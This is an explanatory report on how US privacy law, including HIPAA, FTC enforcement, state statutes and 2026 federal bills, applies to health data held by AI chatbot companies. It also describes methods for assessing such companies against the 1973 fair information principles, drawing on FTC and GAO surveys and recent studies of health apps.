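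The fifth principle requires organizations to make sure that data are reliable for their intended use and to take precautions against misuse. The Privacy Rule has no general standard of accuracy, so it too lacks the first requirement. To prevent misuse, hospitals must train their staff, punish violations and appoint a privacy official, and a separate Security Rule covers electronic files. HHS and state attorneys general enforce HIPAA, but patients cannot sue under it.

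### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA applies to health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data from one format to another, and providers who send bills or similar transactions electronically. It also applies to their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. A therapist who takes only cash and never bills an insurer electronically can fall outside the law.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* notes that HIPAA protects a pharmacy's list of a customer's prescriptions, but not the same list in the discount app where the customer looked for a coupon.

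The Privacy Rule can apply to one of an AI company's products and not to another. A company that drafts visit notes for a hospital is a business associate, and it may use the patients' data only as its contract and the Privacy Rule allow. When the same company offers a chatbot directly to the public, it is normally neither a provider nor a business associate. Experts interviewed for CyberScoop's *Your AI doctor doesn't have to follow the same privacy rules* said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were almost certainly not covered entities when they offered such products.

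Anthropic describes its health product as "built on HIPAA-ready infrastructure", and OpenAI says on its business products page that those products "support" compliance. Such statements can be useful to a hospital that signs a contract with one of these companies, but they give users of the consumer products no rights under HIPAA. Sara Geoghegan of EPIC told CyberScoop that companies often call themselves HIPAA-compliant when they mean that HIPAA places no obligations on them.

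### One record, from hospital to chatbot

Suppose a woman with kidney disease wants a consumer health assistant to explain ten years of test results.

1. While the results are in the hospital's files, the HIPAA Privacy Rule applies, along with her state's law on medical confidentiality.
2. She asks the hospital to send them to the assistant. HIPAA's right of access applies, and HHS guidance says that the hospital may not refuse merely because it distrusts the app. A second federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, prohibits hospitals and software vendors from unreasonably blocking such transfers. Once the data have gone, the hospital is not responsible for what an app she chose herself does with them.
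3. The results may pass through an intermediary. OpenAI uses b.well, a company that gathers records for patients from different providers. When an intermediary does this for the patient or the app, and not for the hospital, HIPAA does not cover its copy. The FTC can hold it to its promises. According to CyberScoop, b.well has voluntarily adopted an industry code of conduct that makes it accountable to the FTC.
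4. The assistant stores the results and answers her questions. The company is subject to the FTC's rules on unfair and deceptive practices, probably to the Health Breach Notification Rule, and to any health data law in her state. The same rules cover what she types. OpenAI promises not to train on conversations in ChatGPT Health, its health product, so training on them anyway could be a deceptive practice. But no general federal law required OpenAI to make that promise.
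5. She prints the assistant's summary and gives it to her doctor, who adds it to her chart. HIPAA covers the doctor's copy and still does not cover the company's.

Her test results stay the same, but between the second and third steps she loses her federal rights to see them and have them amended. She would have kept both rights under the code proposed in 1973.

### Promises and breaches

The FTC's main power comes from a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Most health privacy cases have depended at least partly on deception, so companies can reduce their legal risk by promising less. The FTC also lacks general authority over nonprofits,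 including many hospitals, and usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek fines under the Health Breach Notification Rule. Congress ordered the rule in 2009 for companies that keep personal health records but are not covered by HIPAA. After a breach, a company must notify the FTC and the people affected, and the news media if the breach affected 500 or more residents of a state. The FTC brought its first case under the rule in 2023.

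The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) updated the earlier rule for apps. A personal health record is now an electronic record of someone's identifiable health information that has "the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources" and that a company manages mainly for that person. Health information includes what a company infers about someone's health from data such as their location or recent purchases. A breach now includes a company's own disclosure of health data without the user's authorization, as well as hacking. Authorization requires a "meaningful choice", and the FTC does not accept a notice buried in a long privacy policy. This standard is closer to HEW's test of what the individual reasonably understood than to the four-part version.

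Two of the five commissioners voted against the amendments. They accepted the goal but argued that the FTC had stretched "health care provider" from doctors and hospitals to anyone with a health-related app. The majority had tried to limit the effect by saying that an app must be "more than tangentially" related to health. The dissenters asked whether a gas station's loyalty app would qualify if the station sold Advil, or if it added pregnancy tests.

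The dissenters had a point that that limit is vague, and the vagueness affects chatbots. Many people describe symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot that also writes their emails, and it is hard to say whether such a product is a personal health record. An assistant that gathers charts from several hospitals is easier to classify. The dissenters agreed that even the old rule had covered GoodRx, which collected prescription data from pharmacies and other sources so that customers could manage it, and such an assistant does much the same. One of the two dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, so their narrower reading may matter in practice.

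The rule deals only with breaches. It gives nobody a right to see or correct their data.

### The FTC's cases

GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, was the first company the FTC charged under the breach rule. The FTC alleged that between 2017 and 2020 GoodRx sent information about customers' medications and health conditions to advertising platforms, including Facebook and Google, despite having promised not to. *A Health Privacy 'Check-Up'* (Geoghegan and Winters, 2025) reports that the FTC also accused GoodRx of misrepresenting its compliance with HIPAA. GoodRx paid $1.5 million and agreed not to share health data for advertising. A few months later the FTC brought a similar case against the maker of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app, which paid $100,000. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Second Enforcement Action Under Health Breach Notification Rule*, the order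 bans the company from sharing health data for advertising and requires users' express consent before it shares the data for any other purpose.

BetterHelp, an online counseling service, asked new customers to fill in a questionnaire about their mental health. Feedbagel's *FTC Finalizes $7.8 Million Penalty Against BetterHelp for Sharing Patient Health Data* lists Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest among the companies that received questionnaire information, along with email and IP addresses. The FTC relied on its general powers rather than the breach rule and obtained $7.8 million, which went toward refunds.

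Cerebral, a telehealth company that treats mental illness, shared data with advertising platforms and carelessly mailed more than 6,000 patients promotional postcards, without envelopes, that appeared to reveal their diagnoses. The FTC also accused it of leaving former employees with access to patient files. The Markup's *Cerebral to pay $7 million fine and limit health data use* (2024) reports that the company had to stop using or disclosing health data for most advertising. Monument, an alcohol treatment service, faced similar charges over data it had sent to Meta and Google. The Markup's *FTC Takes Action Against Monument for Sharing Health Data* describes a proposed order with the same kind of advertising ban.

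The latest large case is against Hims & Hers, which sells prescription drugs online for conditions such as hair loss and obesity. The FTC, California and Utah sued the company in July 2026, alleging that it shared health data with Meta and Snap without consent and charged customers before they had spoken to a provider (HealthDay, *FTC Sues Hims & Hers Over Health Privacy and Billing Practices*, 2026). Geoghegan and Winters had reported a year earlier that the company's page for the weight-loss drug Ozempic contained 20 ad trackers and 31 third-party cookies.

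The regulators did not invoke the breach rule against Hims & Hers. Physicians Practice (2026) attributes this to the company providing medical care, which it says puts the company under HIPAA and HHS's jurisdiction. This is at best a partial explanation, because providing care does not by itself bring a company under HIPAA. Coverage depends on electronic transactions with insurers, and a business whose customers pay by card may have none.

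The allegations against all of these companies describe breaches of the 1973 principle of purpose limitation, because people gave them information to get treatment or a discount and the companies used it for advertising. Most also did not tell people where their data went, and Cerebral failed to guard against misuse. The remedies are stricter than the four-part version of the principles. Under notice and choice, GoodRx could have kept sharing data with advertisers once it had disclosed the practice and offered an opt-out, but the order against it prohibits this.

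None of these orders was about training a model on health data. In other cases, the FTC has made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, and it could order the same remedy for models built on improperly obtained health data.

### State laws

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, is the strictest of the state laws written for health data outside HIPAA. It applies to companies of any size and to nonprofits. Its definition of consumer health data includes anything a company infers about someone's health from other information, explicitly including inferences made by algorithms or machine learning. If a chatbot company inferred from a user's questions that she was pregnant, that inference would be health data under the law.

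Under Washington State's My Health My Data Act, a company needs consent to collect health data beyond what it needs for the service a person requested, and separate consent to share the data. To sell the data, it needs a signed authorization, which expires after a year. These rules restore most of the third HEW principle, which requires consent for new uses of personal data. People can also obtain a list of the third parties that have received their data. HEW wanted this right, and HIPAA mostly omits it. People can have their data deleted, including by those third parties, and they can sue. The law has no standard of accuracy and no right of correction, so it implements the fourth principle, the right to correct or amend a record, mainly by letting people delete their data.

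Nevada has a similar but narrower law that only the state can enforce. California treats many apps that store medical information as health providers, and its general privacy law adds a right to correct data. Maryland's general privacy law allows a company to collect sensitive data, including health data, only where strictly necessary for the product the customer requested, and it prohibits selling that data even with consent. New York's legislature passed a health privacy bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it that December. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) was still urging the state to pass such a law the following May.

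States have also begun to regulate chatbots that people use for mental health. Utah's 2025 law is the closest to the 1973 principles. A company that offers a mental health chatbot must tell users that the chatbot is not human. The company may not sell or share users' health information or messages, with limited exceptions such as sending them to a health plan at the user's request. It also may not use the messages to choose which advertisements to show users.

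In the same year, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI, although licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. Both laws mostly regulate who may practice therapy and contain little about the conversations companies have already stored. More rules are likely, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots this year.

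### Federal proposals in late 2026

The *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026*, a bill that Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced in June 2026, defines health data to include inquiries about health made "through prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system". The bill would bar data brokers from selling or sharing such data, and bar anyone from passing them to a broker. It makes exceptions for conduct that HIPAA permits, for news, and for disclosures the person has authorized. Violators could have to pay up to 15% of their parent company's yearly revenue, and individuals could sue for damages.

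The bill would restrict chatbots less than its definition suggests. A data broker is a company that trades in data it did not collect directly from the people concerned, so an AI company would not be acting as a broker when it handles prompts from its own users. The company could not sell those prompts to a broker, but it could still train on them or share them with an advertiser that was not a broker. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a companion bill in July. Both bills went to committee, and neither is law.

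Senator Bill Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act would require HHS to write HIPAA-like rules for health data that HIPAA does not cover. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, people could see, correct and transfer their data, and have it deleted within 30 days. Companies would need written permission to sell the data or use it for marketing. Stronger state laws would remain in force, but individuals could not sue under the act.

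The Senate health committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 22 votes to 0 on July 30, 2026, and it has been on the full Senate's calendar since August. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) says the changes would bar companies from collecting or keeping more health data than reasonably necessary and require HHS to issue binding rules on how much data developers may use to train and run AI models. But the committee dropped a requirement that would have helped the woman with kidney disease. The Senate HELP Committee's summary of the original bill, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, says that a company receiving records at a patient's request would have had to tell the patient that HIPAA no longer protected them.

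Even if Congress passed the bill, HHS would have 18 months to write the rules, and companies could challenge them in court. Gary Liu, who wrote the Petrie-Flom Center's analysis, points to a 2024 HHS rule that gave extra protection to reproductive health records. A federal judge in Texas struck it down about a year later. Liu expects the agencies to write cautious rules that stay close to HIPAA and treat a step count much like a fertility log.

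Other bills deal with parts of the problem. In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would restrict training on minors' data. The committee first removed the right to sue (EPIC, *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). The People-First Chatbot Act, a July House bill, would set privacy and security duties for all chatbot providers. Only one of these measures, a bill on cybersecurity at health care organizations, has passed either chamber. The Senate approved it by unanimous consent around the end of September, and it still has to pass the House (Greig, *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill*, 2026).

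The FTC, meanwhile, is using its existing powers. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that on October 14 the agency had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents in a consumer protection investigation. The demands reportedly run to more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to compel executives to answer questions. The investigation is not specifically about health data, but such documents could show whether the companies have kept their promises about health conversations. The FTC has not announced charges against either company.

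The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

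## Measuring a system against the principles

American law protects the same test results differently depending on who holds them. An assessor can apply the fair information principles to any holder, even one that no law binds, but first has to turn them into a test. Almost every company would say it keeps no secret record systems. To check this claim, the assessor has to choose a version of the principles, define the system, write the questions, and decide what evidence to accept and how to grade it.

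### From a principle to a question

When the woman with kidney disease sends ten years of test results to a consumer health assistant, "the system" could mean just the app on her phone, or it could also include the intermediary that fetched the results, the company's stored conversations, any models it trains on them, and any advertiser that receives data from the app. An assessor who looks only at the app will miss much of what could go wrong. The assessment therefore best starts with a map of the data flows that shows what data enter the system, where they come from, who keeps copies, who can open them, where they go next and when someone deletes them. The assessor should also record the exact product and the date, because companies offer hospitals and consumers different terms and change those terms over time.

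VA (2015), an assessment by the US Department of Veterans Affairs of its Environmental Agents Service Registries, calls this overview "the most important section".

Next, the assessor replaces each principle with questions that two people would probably answer the same way. "Does the company respect purpose limitation?" is too vague, so the assessor might instead ask, "Does the company train models on a new user's conversations under the default settings?" That question has a yes or no answer, and the assessor can say in advance what would count as evidence.

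The evidence comes in three grades. *Stated* evidence is what the company says in its privacy policy, help pages, contracts or official forms. *Observed* evidence is what an outsider can see by using the product, for example by opening a test account or recording what the app transmits. *Verified* evidence comes from an independent party, such as an auditor or regulator, who has examined the company's internal systems.

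| 1973 principle | Example question | Stated | Observed | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No secret record systems | Can users learn of every place that holds their data? | The policy lists recipients | A tester records where the app sends data | An auditor compares the list with the company's databases |
| A way to find out contents and uses | Does a request return everything, including inferences? | A help page describes requests | A tester enters known facts and looks for them in the copy | An auditor compares the copy with the stored record |
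| No new purpose without consent | Does the company train on conversations by default? | The policy promises not to | A tester checks the default setting | An auditor traces the training data to their source |
| A way to correct records | Does a correction reach every copy? | The policy offers correction | A tester corrects a planted error and asks again | An auditor searches other copies for the old value |
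| Reliable data, precautions against misuse | Do imported results match the originals, and who can open them? | A security page describes the safeguards | A tester compares the two sets and tries the login protections | An auditor checks access logs and tries to break in |

A higher grade of evidence is not always available. Outsiders cannot observe what a company leaves out of its training data, so a tester may have only the company's promise and a settings page. The promise is still worth recording, because the FTC can act if the company breaks it. Verified evidence covers only what the verifier examined. For example, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the VA's independent inspector general, concerns patient safety, so a good result would be little evidence of how well the tools protect privacy.

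For each question, the assessor can record "met", "partly met", "not met" or "unknown", along with the grade of evidence. "Unknown" is separate from "not met" because a company that says nothing about deletion may still delete data promptly. If a statement conflicts with a careful observation, the observation should count for more. Combining the marks into one score is risky because a good login system could offset selling diagnoses to advertisers.

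### The FTC's surveys of 1998 and 2000

The FTC made the first large attempts to measure organizations in this way. For two weeks in March 1998, 40 of its staff searched more than 1,400 websites for privacy statements. Of the 674 sites in the sample meant to represent all US commercial sites, 92% collected personal information, but only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it. About 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. Among health sites, 88% collected personal information and only 14% disclosed anything about their practices.

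In 2000, 88% of the large sites in the FTC's new random sample had at least one privacy statement, but the FTC counted even "This is a secure order form" as one. It therefore decided to grade the statements' content against its four-part version of the principles.

The sample came from a list of 5,672 ".com" domains, each with at least 39,000 visitors in January 2000. The FTC reports that its staff took every seventh domain, which gave a pool of 811. They then examined randomly chosen batches until they had enough sites. They left out pornographic, foreign and inaccessible sites, sites for children or for other businesses, and duplicates. This left 335 sites, of which 324 collected information that could identify someone. Staff also examined the 100 busiest sites and kept 91, of which 90 collected such information.

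Sixteen employees spent up to 20 minutes on each site and printed every privacy statement they found. A second person then looked for anything they had missed. Another 17 employees scored the printouts in pairs. The members of each pair first worked separately, agreeing on 92% of the answers, and then settled the rest by discussion.

| Part | What earned credit | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
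| Notice | A privacy policy that says anything about which data the site collects, how it uses them internally and whether it discloses them | 55% | 89% |
| Choice | A choice about messages from the site and about disclosure to others, or a statement that the site does neither | 50% | 67% |
| Access | An offer to let people review, correct or delete at least some data | 43% | 83% |
| Security | Any statement that the site takes steps to provide security | 55% | 74% |
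| All four | Credit for every part | 20% (65 of 324) | 42% (38 of 90) |

The FTC described these sites as meeting the principles "at least in part" because its staff followed an "at least some" rule. A site earned credit for access if it let people update an email address, even if it held a long purchase history they could not see.

The results depended heavily on the scoring rules, and the FTC published what would have happened under different ones. If staff had accepted either kind of choice instead of requiring both, 27% of the random sample and 63% of the busiest sites would have passed all four parts. If they had kept the original choice rule but required sites to let people correct or delete their data as well as review it, the figures would have been 11% and 27%. The pass rate for the busiest sites could therefore have been 27% or 63% on the same printouts, while sampling error put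 the random sample's 20% between about 16% and 25%.

### How good drafting earned a pass

Imagine a health website that asks visitors for their symptoms and sells the answers to advertisers. Its privacy policy makes five short statements:

- We collect email addresses.
- We use them to send a newsletter, which you can cancel.
- We share postal addresses with our partners unless you object.
- You can update your email address at any time.
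- We take steps to keep your data secure.

This site would have passed all four parts under the FTC's rules, although its policy doesn't mention the symptoms. The FTC warned that its staff had assessed only stated practices, and that the results gave "a picture that is both simpler and clearer than the underlying reality".

Some policies contradicted themselves. One company asked customers to get in touch if they wanted its emails, which suggested that nobody else would receive any. It then told people who did not want emails to write in and ask not to receive them, and promised only to do its best. When a site offered different kinds of choice for different data, staff recorded the weakest kind. But a site still received credit for choice even if it let people refuse disclosure to only some outside companies.

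The FTC also checked whether the sites let third parties place cookies, small files that let a company recognize a returning browser. Six interns visited the sites with browsers set to warn them about cookies, and their observations can be compared with the sites' statements. Most of the third parties they found were advertising networks that built profiles of people across many sites. In the random sample, 192 of the 335 sites allowed third-party cookies, and only 42 of those 192 told visitors that third parties might place cookies or collect information.

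Among the 91 busiest sites, 71 allowed third-party cookies, and 35 of those did not disclose it. Yet 80 of the 91 received credit for notice. Even if the 11 sites that did not were all among the 35, at least 24 sites received credit without telling visitors that outside companies might be tracking them. The law the FTC was recommending to Congress would have required them to disclose this.

An outside endorsement did not guarantee that a site met all four parts either. Private programs such as TRUSTe let a website display a privacy seal if it followed certain practices and accepted monitoring. Of the 27 sites in the random sample that displayed a seal, only 14 met all four. That was much better than average, but a seal was evidence that a site followed the program's own rules, so an assessor would have to read those rules.

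### Commissioner Swindle's dissent

The FTC approved the 2000 report by three votes to two. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to both the recommended law and the measurements behind it.

He pointed out that a test of statements can also fail a site that behaves well. An online shop might email customers a full record of their order and its destination, but it got no credit for access unless its privacy policy mentioned this. Likewise, a site could have excellent security and say nothing about it. The FTC's own advisory committee had concluded that providing security mattered more than describing it.

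Swindle also objected to a comparison with the previous year. In 1999 Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, had found that 10% of a random sample of sites and 22% of the busiest ones addressed all four parts. The FTC compared these figures with its own 20% and 42%. But Culnan had asked less demanding questions, and Swindle calculated that the most comparable scoring would have raised the 2000 figures to 25% and 57%. The FTC had therefore understated the improvement, which weakened its argument that self-regulation was failing.

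Swindle's other main objection was to requiring all four parts for a pass. The FTC had conceded that "reasonable access" might sometimes mean no access, yet a justified refusal earned no credit in the survey. He thought access arguably mattered less for ordinary shopping data, but he made an exception for "sensitive financial and medical information". His argument therefore gives little reason to drop the access test for a health assistant. His criticism of the evidence is still sound, and it applies to any assessment that relies on privacy policies.

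### The GAO turns the test on the government

Two House Republicans, Dick Armey and Billy Tauzin, asked how the government's websites would do on the FTC's test. In July 2000, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 65 sites: those of 32 agencies that handled most of the government's contact with the public, 32 chosen at random, and the FTC's own. FTC staff trained the auditors in the method.

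GAO's *Internet Privacy* (2000) reports that 69% of the federal agency sites reviewed met the criteria for notice, 45% for choice, 17% for access and 23% for security. Only 3% met all four. The sites included those of the Food and Drug Administration and the veterans' health service.

The agencies replied that the GAO had used the wrong version of the principles. They had to follow the Privacy Act of 1974 and instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), not the FTC's four parts. Sally Katzen of OMB compared the results to a complaint "that an apple lacks a thick, orange rind", according to Government Executive's *OMB raps critique of Web privacy policies* (2000). Even the FTC objected. Its spokesman, Eric London, said that choice on a commercial site "is not the same as in a government Web site", according to Government Executive's *Republicans blast federal Web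 sites' privacy standards* (2000).

The agencies had a good argument about access. The Privacy Act lets people see and amend many federal records whether or not a website mentions it, so the 17% figure reflects the websites' wording more than people's rights. But the act does not cover every file, and visitors are unlikely to use a right they don't know about. The Environmental Protection Agency added that a site that used an email address only to answer a question should not need notices about the other principles. The GAO, like the FTC before it, counted even an email address on a feedback form as collection.

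Six days before this report, the GAO released another that measured federal sites against OMB's privacy policy. Hartley (2000), in *GAO findings on government privacy issues differ*, writes that the earlier report found data privacy on federal sites fairly strong. Nearly all of the 70 sites in that study had posted privacy policies, although Government Executive gave the number as 69 in one article and 67 in the other. Within a week, the GAO had therefore reported that federal sites were doing well under OMB's policy and that almost none of them met the standard used in the later report.

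An AI company could reply, as the agencies did, that the five principles of 1973 are not binding on it, and it would be right, since no American law makes them so. An assessor can still use the principles as a benchmark, provided they state which version they are using and do not describe a failure to meet it as a legal violation.

### Privacy impact assessments

The US government's official form of this method is the privacy impact assessment. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to carry one out for any information technology that collects, maintains or distributes identifiable information, and again when they substantially change the technology. The *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) Repository*, an entry in the federal data catalog, describes the assessment as an analysis of how an agency collects, stores, protects, shares and manages the information.

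Other agencies use longer versions of the principles than the FTC did. The Department of Homeland Security adopted eight in 2008: transparency, individual participation, purpose specification, data minimization, use limitation, data quality and integrity, security, and accountability and auditing. OMB's Circular A-130, which sets information policy for the executive branch, has listed nine since its 2016 revision, including a separate one requiring agencies to have legal authority to handle the data. The VA has also written its own code, in which it promises people a list of disclosures made outside the department.

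An assessment of ChatGPT by HHS (2025) shows how the process can work. HHS was making ChatGPT available to staff in all its divisions for tasks such as drafting and summarizing. Its rules prohibit staff from entering patients' health information or other personal data, so the assessment deals mainly with the account details of between 50,000 and 99,999 employees and contractors.

HHS acknowledges that any name or address someone types becomes part of the conversation history, which the system stores for 30 days. It also states three times that ChatGPT "will train the model on personal inputs for optimization". Yet HHS answered "None" to the form's question about secondary uses of personal data, "e.g., testing, training, or research". The staff who filled in the form may have been thinking only of account details. If so, they did not assess the use most likely to matter if an employee broke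 the rules and pasted in a patient's record.

Other answers have similar problems. HHS says that submitting personal data is voluntary, then says that users cannot opt out because their employment requires it. Its answer on accuracy covers usernames and other account details but not what ChatGPT writes about people. Reviewers at four stages approved the assessment within two days, and one commented that "All necessary questions have been answered."

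The FDA, an agency within HHS, took a similar approach to an AI cloud platform, which it says is not designed to collect personal data beyond user credentials. This may well be accurate, but it makes the definition of the system very important, because most of the remaining questions are easy to answer once an agency has decided that a tool holds only credentials.

Patient data are harder to exclude from a tool that listens to medical appointments. The NHS's *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DPIA* helps British health organizations assess software that records a consultation and drafts a summary or letter. A DPIA, or data protection impact assessment, is the European counterpart of the American form. A hospital using the template still has to check that the template describes the product the hospital bought.

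These assessments are more detailed than most privacy policies, and publishing them lets outsiders find contradictions. But the organization that runs the system usually writes and approves the answers itself, so they are stated evidence unless someone independent has checked them against the system.

### Twelve health chatbots

Yener, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust This Chatbot?*, applied a similar method to AI products that people use for their own health. They searched Apple's and Google's US app stores for three phrases, such as "healthcare chatbot", and took the first 20 results for each phrase in each store. From these 120 results they kept 11 apps that were available in both stores, had at least 5,000 downloads on Google Play and contained a health chatbot. They added a medical chatbot that runs inside ChatGPT. The 12 products included symptom checkers, therapy chatbots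 and a skin scanner.

The researchers' checklist had 59 items and drew on the GDPR, HIPAA, California's privacy law and the 1973 principles. It covered signing up, using the app and reading its privacy policy. They opened test accounts, asked each chatbot common health questions and spent at least 20 minutes looking for privacy controls.

| Phase and grade of evidence | Finding | Apps, out of 12 |
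|---|---|---|
| Sign-up (observed) | Showed a privacy policy | 6 |
| | Let users refuse data sharing | 2 |
| | Asked to track activity in other apps or websites | 3 |
| Use (observed) | Let users limit or turn off data collection | 7 |
| | Let users view their health records | 8 |
| | Let users download their health information | 3 |
| | Offered extra login security, such as two-step verification | 1 |
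| Privacy policy (stated) | Explained why the company collects data | 11 |
| | Gave a retention period | 5 |
| | Explained how it handles health data specifically | 4 |
| | Explained its security measures | 3 |
| | Explained what happens after a data breach | 0 |

The study improves on the FTC's method because the researchers used the apps as well as reading about them. A policy that promises access is less convincing if a tester cannot find a way to download anything. But although seven apps offered a way to limit data collection, the researchers could not see whether the companies' servers applied the setting.

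Two researchers tried the checklist on the same app and compared their answers. Their agreement was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then clarified the criteria and divided the remaining apps between them, so only one person scored each. In this respect the scoring was less reliable than that of the FTC, which had two people score every site that had a privacy statement.

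A policy can also do well on some of the questions because of its wording. The researchers recorded whether each policy mentioned HIPAA and found it notable that only one did. But they recognized that HIPAA may not cover many of these apps, and for an app it doesn't cover, leaving it out may be more honest than claiming to follow it. A better question would be whether the policy correctly explains which laws apply.

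Yener and colleagues say that their checklist is not specific to AI and could be used for many kinds of mobile app. They list no question about whether a company trains models on its users' conversations, so an app could do well on the checklist even if the company used every symptom its users typed to build its next model. They also note that public policies and visible features may not reveal hidden processing or undisclosed partners. Twenty minutes with a test account could not show whether the 11 companies that gave reasons for collecting data used it only for those reasons.

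## Notice

The HEW committee wanted every organization to publish a yearly notice describing its whole record system. Anyone could read it, including reporters, legislators and people with no record in the system. The notice could be useful even if few patients read it, because one curious outsider could expose a badly run system.

A privacy policy has a narrower purpose because the FTC's four-part version of the principles calls for a website to inform only its own visitors. As a result, according to *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (Susser, 2019), a company can do more or less what it wants with people's data if it tells them and they proceed.

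If a developer trains a model on a hospital's old charts, the patients may never have a reason to look for the policy on the developer's website. A public notice would at least let a journalist or a patients' group find out about the training.

The company also decides what its policy contains. Reidenberg, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy Harms and the Effectiveness of the Notice and Choice Framework*, explain that the general ban on deception does not let the FTC require a company to have a privacy policy or dictate the policy's contents. The HEW committee avoided this problem by specifying in its draft code what the notice must contain.

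### What the 1973 notice would contain today

Most of the committee's list carries over to a health AI system fairly easily.

| The 1973 notice | What a health AI system would disclose |
|---|---|
| Categories of sources | Where the training data came from, such as hospital charts, web text or users' conversations |
| Categories and number of people | How many people's records the developer trained on, including people who never used the product |
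| Categories of data | What users type, the records they import, and what the system infers, such as a pregnancy or depression |
| Every type of use, with the classes of users | Whether conversations serve only to answer questions or also to train models or target advertising, and which outside companies receive them |
| Policy on storage, retention and disposal | How long the company keeps conversations, and what happens to a model trained on ones it later deletes |

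Outside companies matter more now than they did in 1973, because many health apps send their users' messages to another company's model. The notice proposed by the committee would have had to list only classes of data users, and California's privacy law likewise requires only the categories of third parties. The GDPR requires "recipients or categories of recipients", but European regulators say in their guidance that this will generally mean naming the recipients. A policy that mentions only "AI service providers" might therefore meet California's requirement but not the GDPR's.

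The 1973 list does not cover how well a system works, so a developer could comply with all of it without saying how often its model is wrong or for which patients.

### Twenty-five mental health apps

*What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much companies disclose by comparing the behavior of 25 Android apps for mental health and coaching with their privacy policies. Each app had at least 10,000 downloads. Ten were AI companions or chatbots, including Replika and Wysa. The others offered meditation, journaling, self-help or sessions with human therapists and coaches.

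The researchers first examined the apps' code without running it. One program listed the permissions each app could request, such as microphone access. Another searched for 432 known trackers, which are ready-made components that other companies supply to count visits, report crashes or measure advertising.

The researchers then used 20 of the apps on a Samsung phone and recorded which servers the apps contacted. The other five required a code or account from an employer or health provider. The researchers decrypted the traffic of eight apps, but for the other 12 they could see only where the data went. They typed the phrase "PURPLE-CANARY-1234" into chats so they could recognize it in the traffic. In the decrypted traffic, the phrase went to the apps' own servers, and the researchers could not follow it further.

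Two language models searched the policies for statements about cameras, microphones, AI providers, trackers and advertising. Two of the researchers also labeled the policies by hand. The models disagreed with the final human labels in 7 of 240 cases, too few to affect the main results.

| Practice | Found | Disclosed in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trackers in the apps' code | 127 | 19 by name (15%) |
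| Camera and microphone permissions | 33 | 20 (61%) |
| Apps whose policies say that outside AI companies process user data | 14 | 5 name the companies |

Nineteen of the 20 apps contained at least one tracker that their policies did not name, and 13 policies named no trackers. The policy for Talkie, an AI companion app, named none of the app's 21 trackers. When the researchers used the apps, 14 contacted at least one service that sells advertising or measures its results.

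The policies also omitted some of the AI processing. Rocky, a coaching app, sent the text of each coaching message to an Amazon service that reads it aloud, but its policy mentions neither Amazon nor synthetic speech. The researchers could see this only because the app contacted Amazon directly from the phone. An outsider testing an app cannot see whether the app's own server passes messages to an AI company, so the policy may be the only evidence. Seven of the policies that mentioned AI did not state whether the company trained models on what users wrote.

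The 15% figure is not a rate of lawbreaking, because a policy that said "we use analytics services" earned no credit, even though California law accepts categories. Some of the trackers only report crashes, and the researchers did not establish what data each tracker received. An app may also never use a permission in its code. Limbic told the researchers that its microphone permission had come with a customer-support component and that its app never used the microphone.

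Georgiou and colleagues say that their findings are not direct evidence of deliberate misconduct, and many developers may install components without knowing what data those components collect. But not knowing is a weak excuse, since Google, Meta and AppsFlyer, which supply several of the most common trackers, require app makers to disclose them to users.

Nine of the 20 apps asked questions about mental health before the user had created an account. Aura assured users that their answers were "private and will not be shared", while its policy named only one of its 11 trackers. The study does not show that Aura shared those answers, but a user who read both the assurance and the policy would not have known how many other companies' components were in the app.

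### Notice in the clinic

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 46% were not sure whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Another 37% said that none had, and 16% said that one had.

Doctors report far more use. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says that over 80% "now use AI professionally", but the full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), shows that 72% used AI for at least one of 17 listed tasks. The AMA reached 81% for "any awareness or use" by adding another 9% who were uncertain which of these uses their practice offered.

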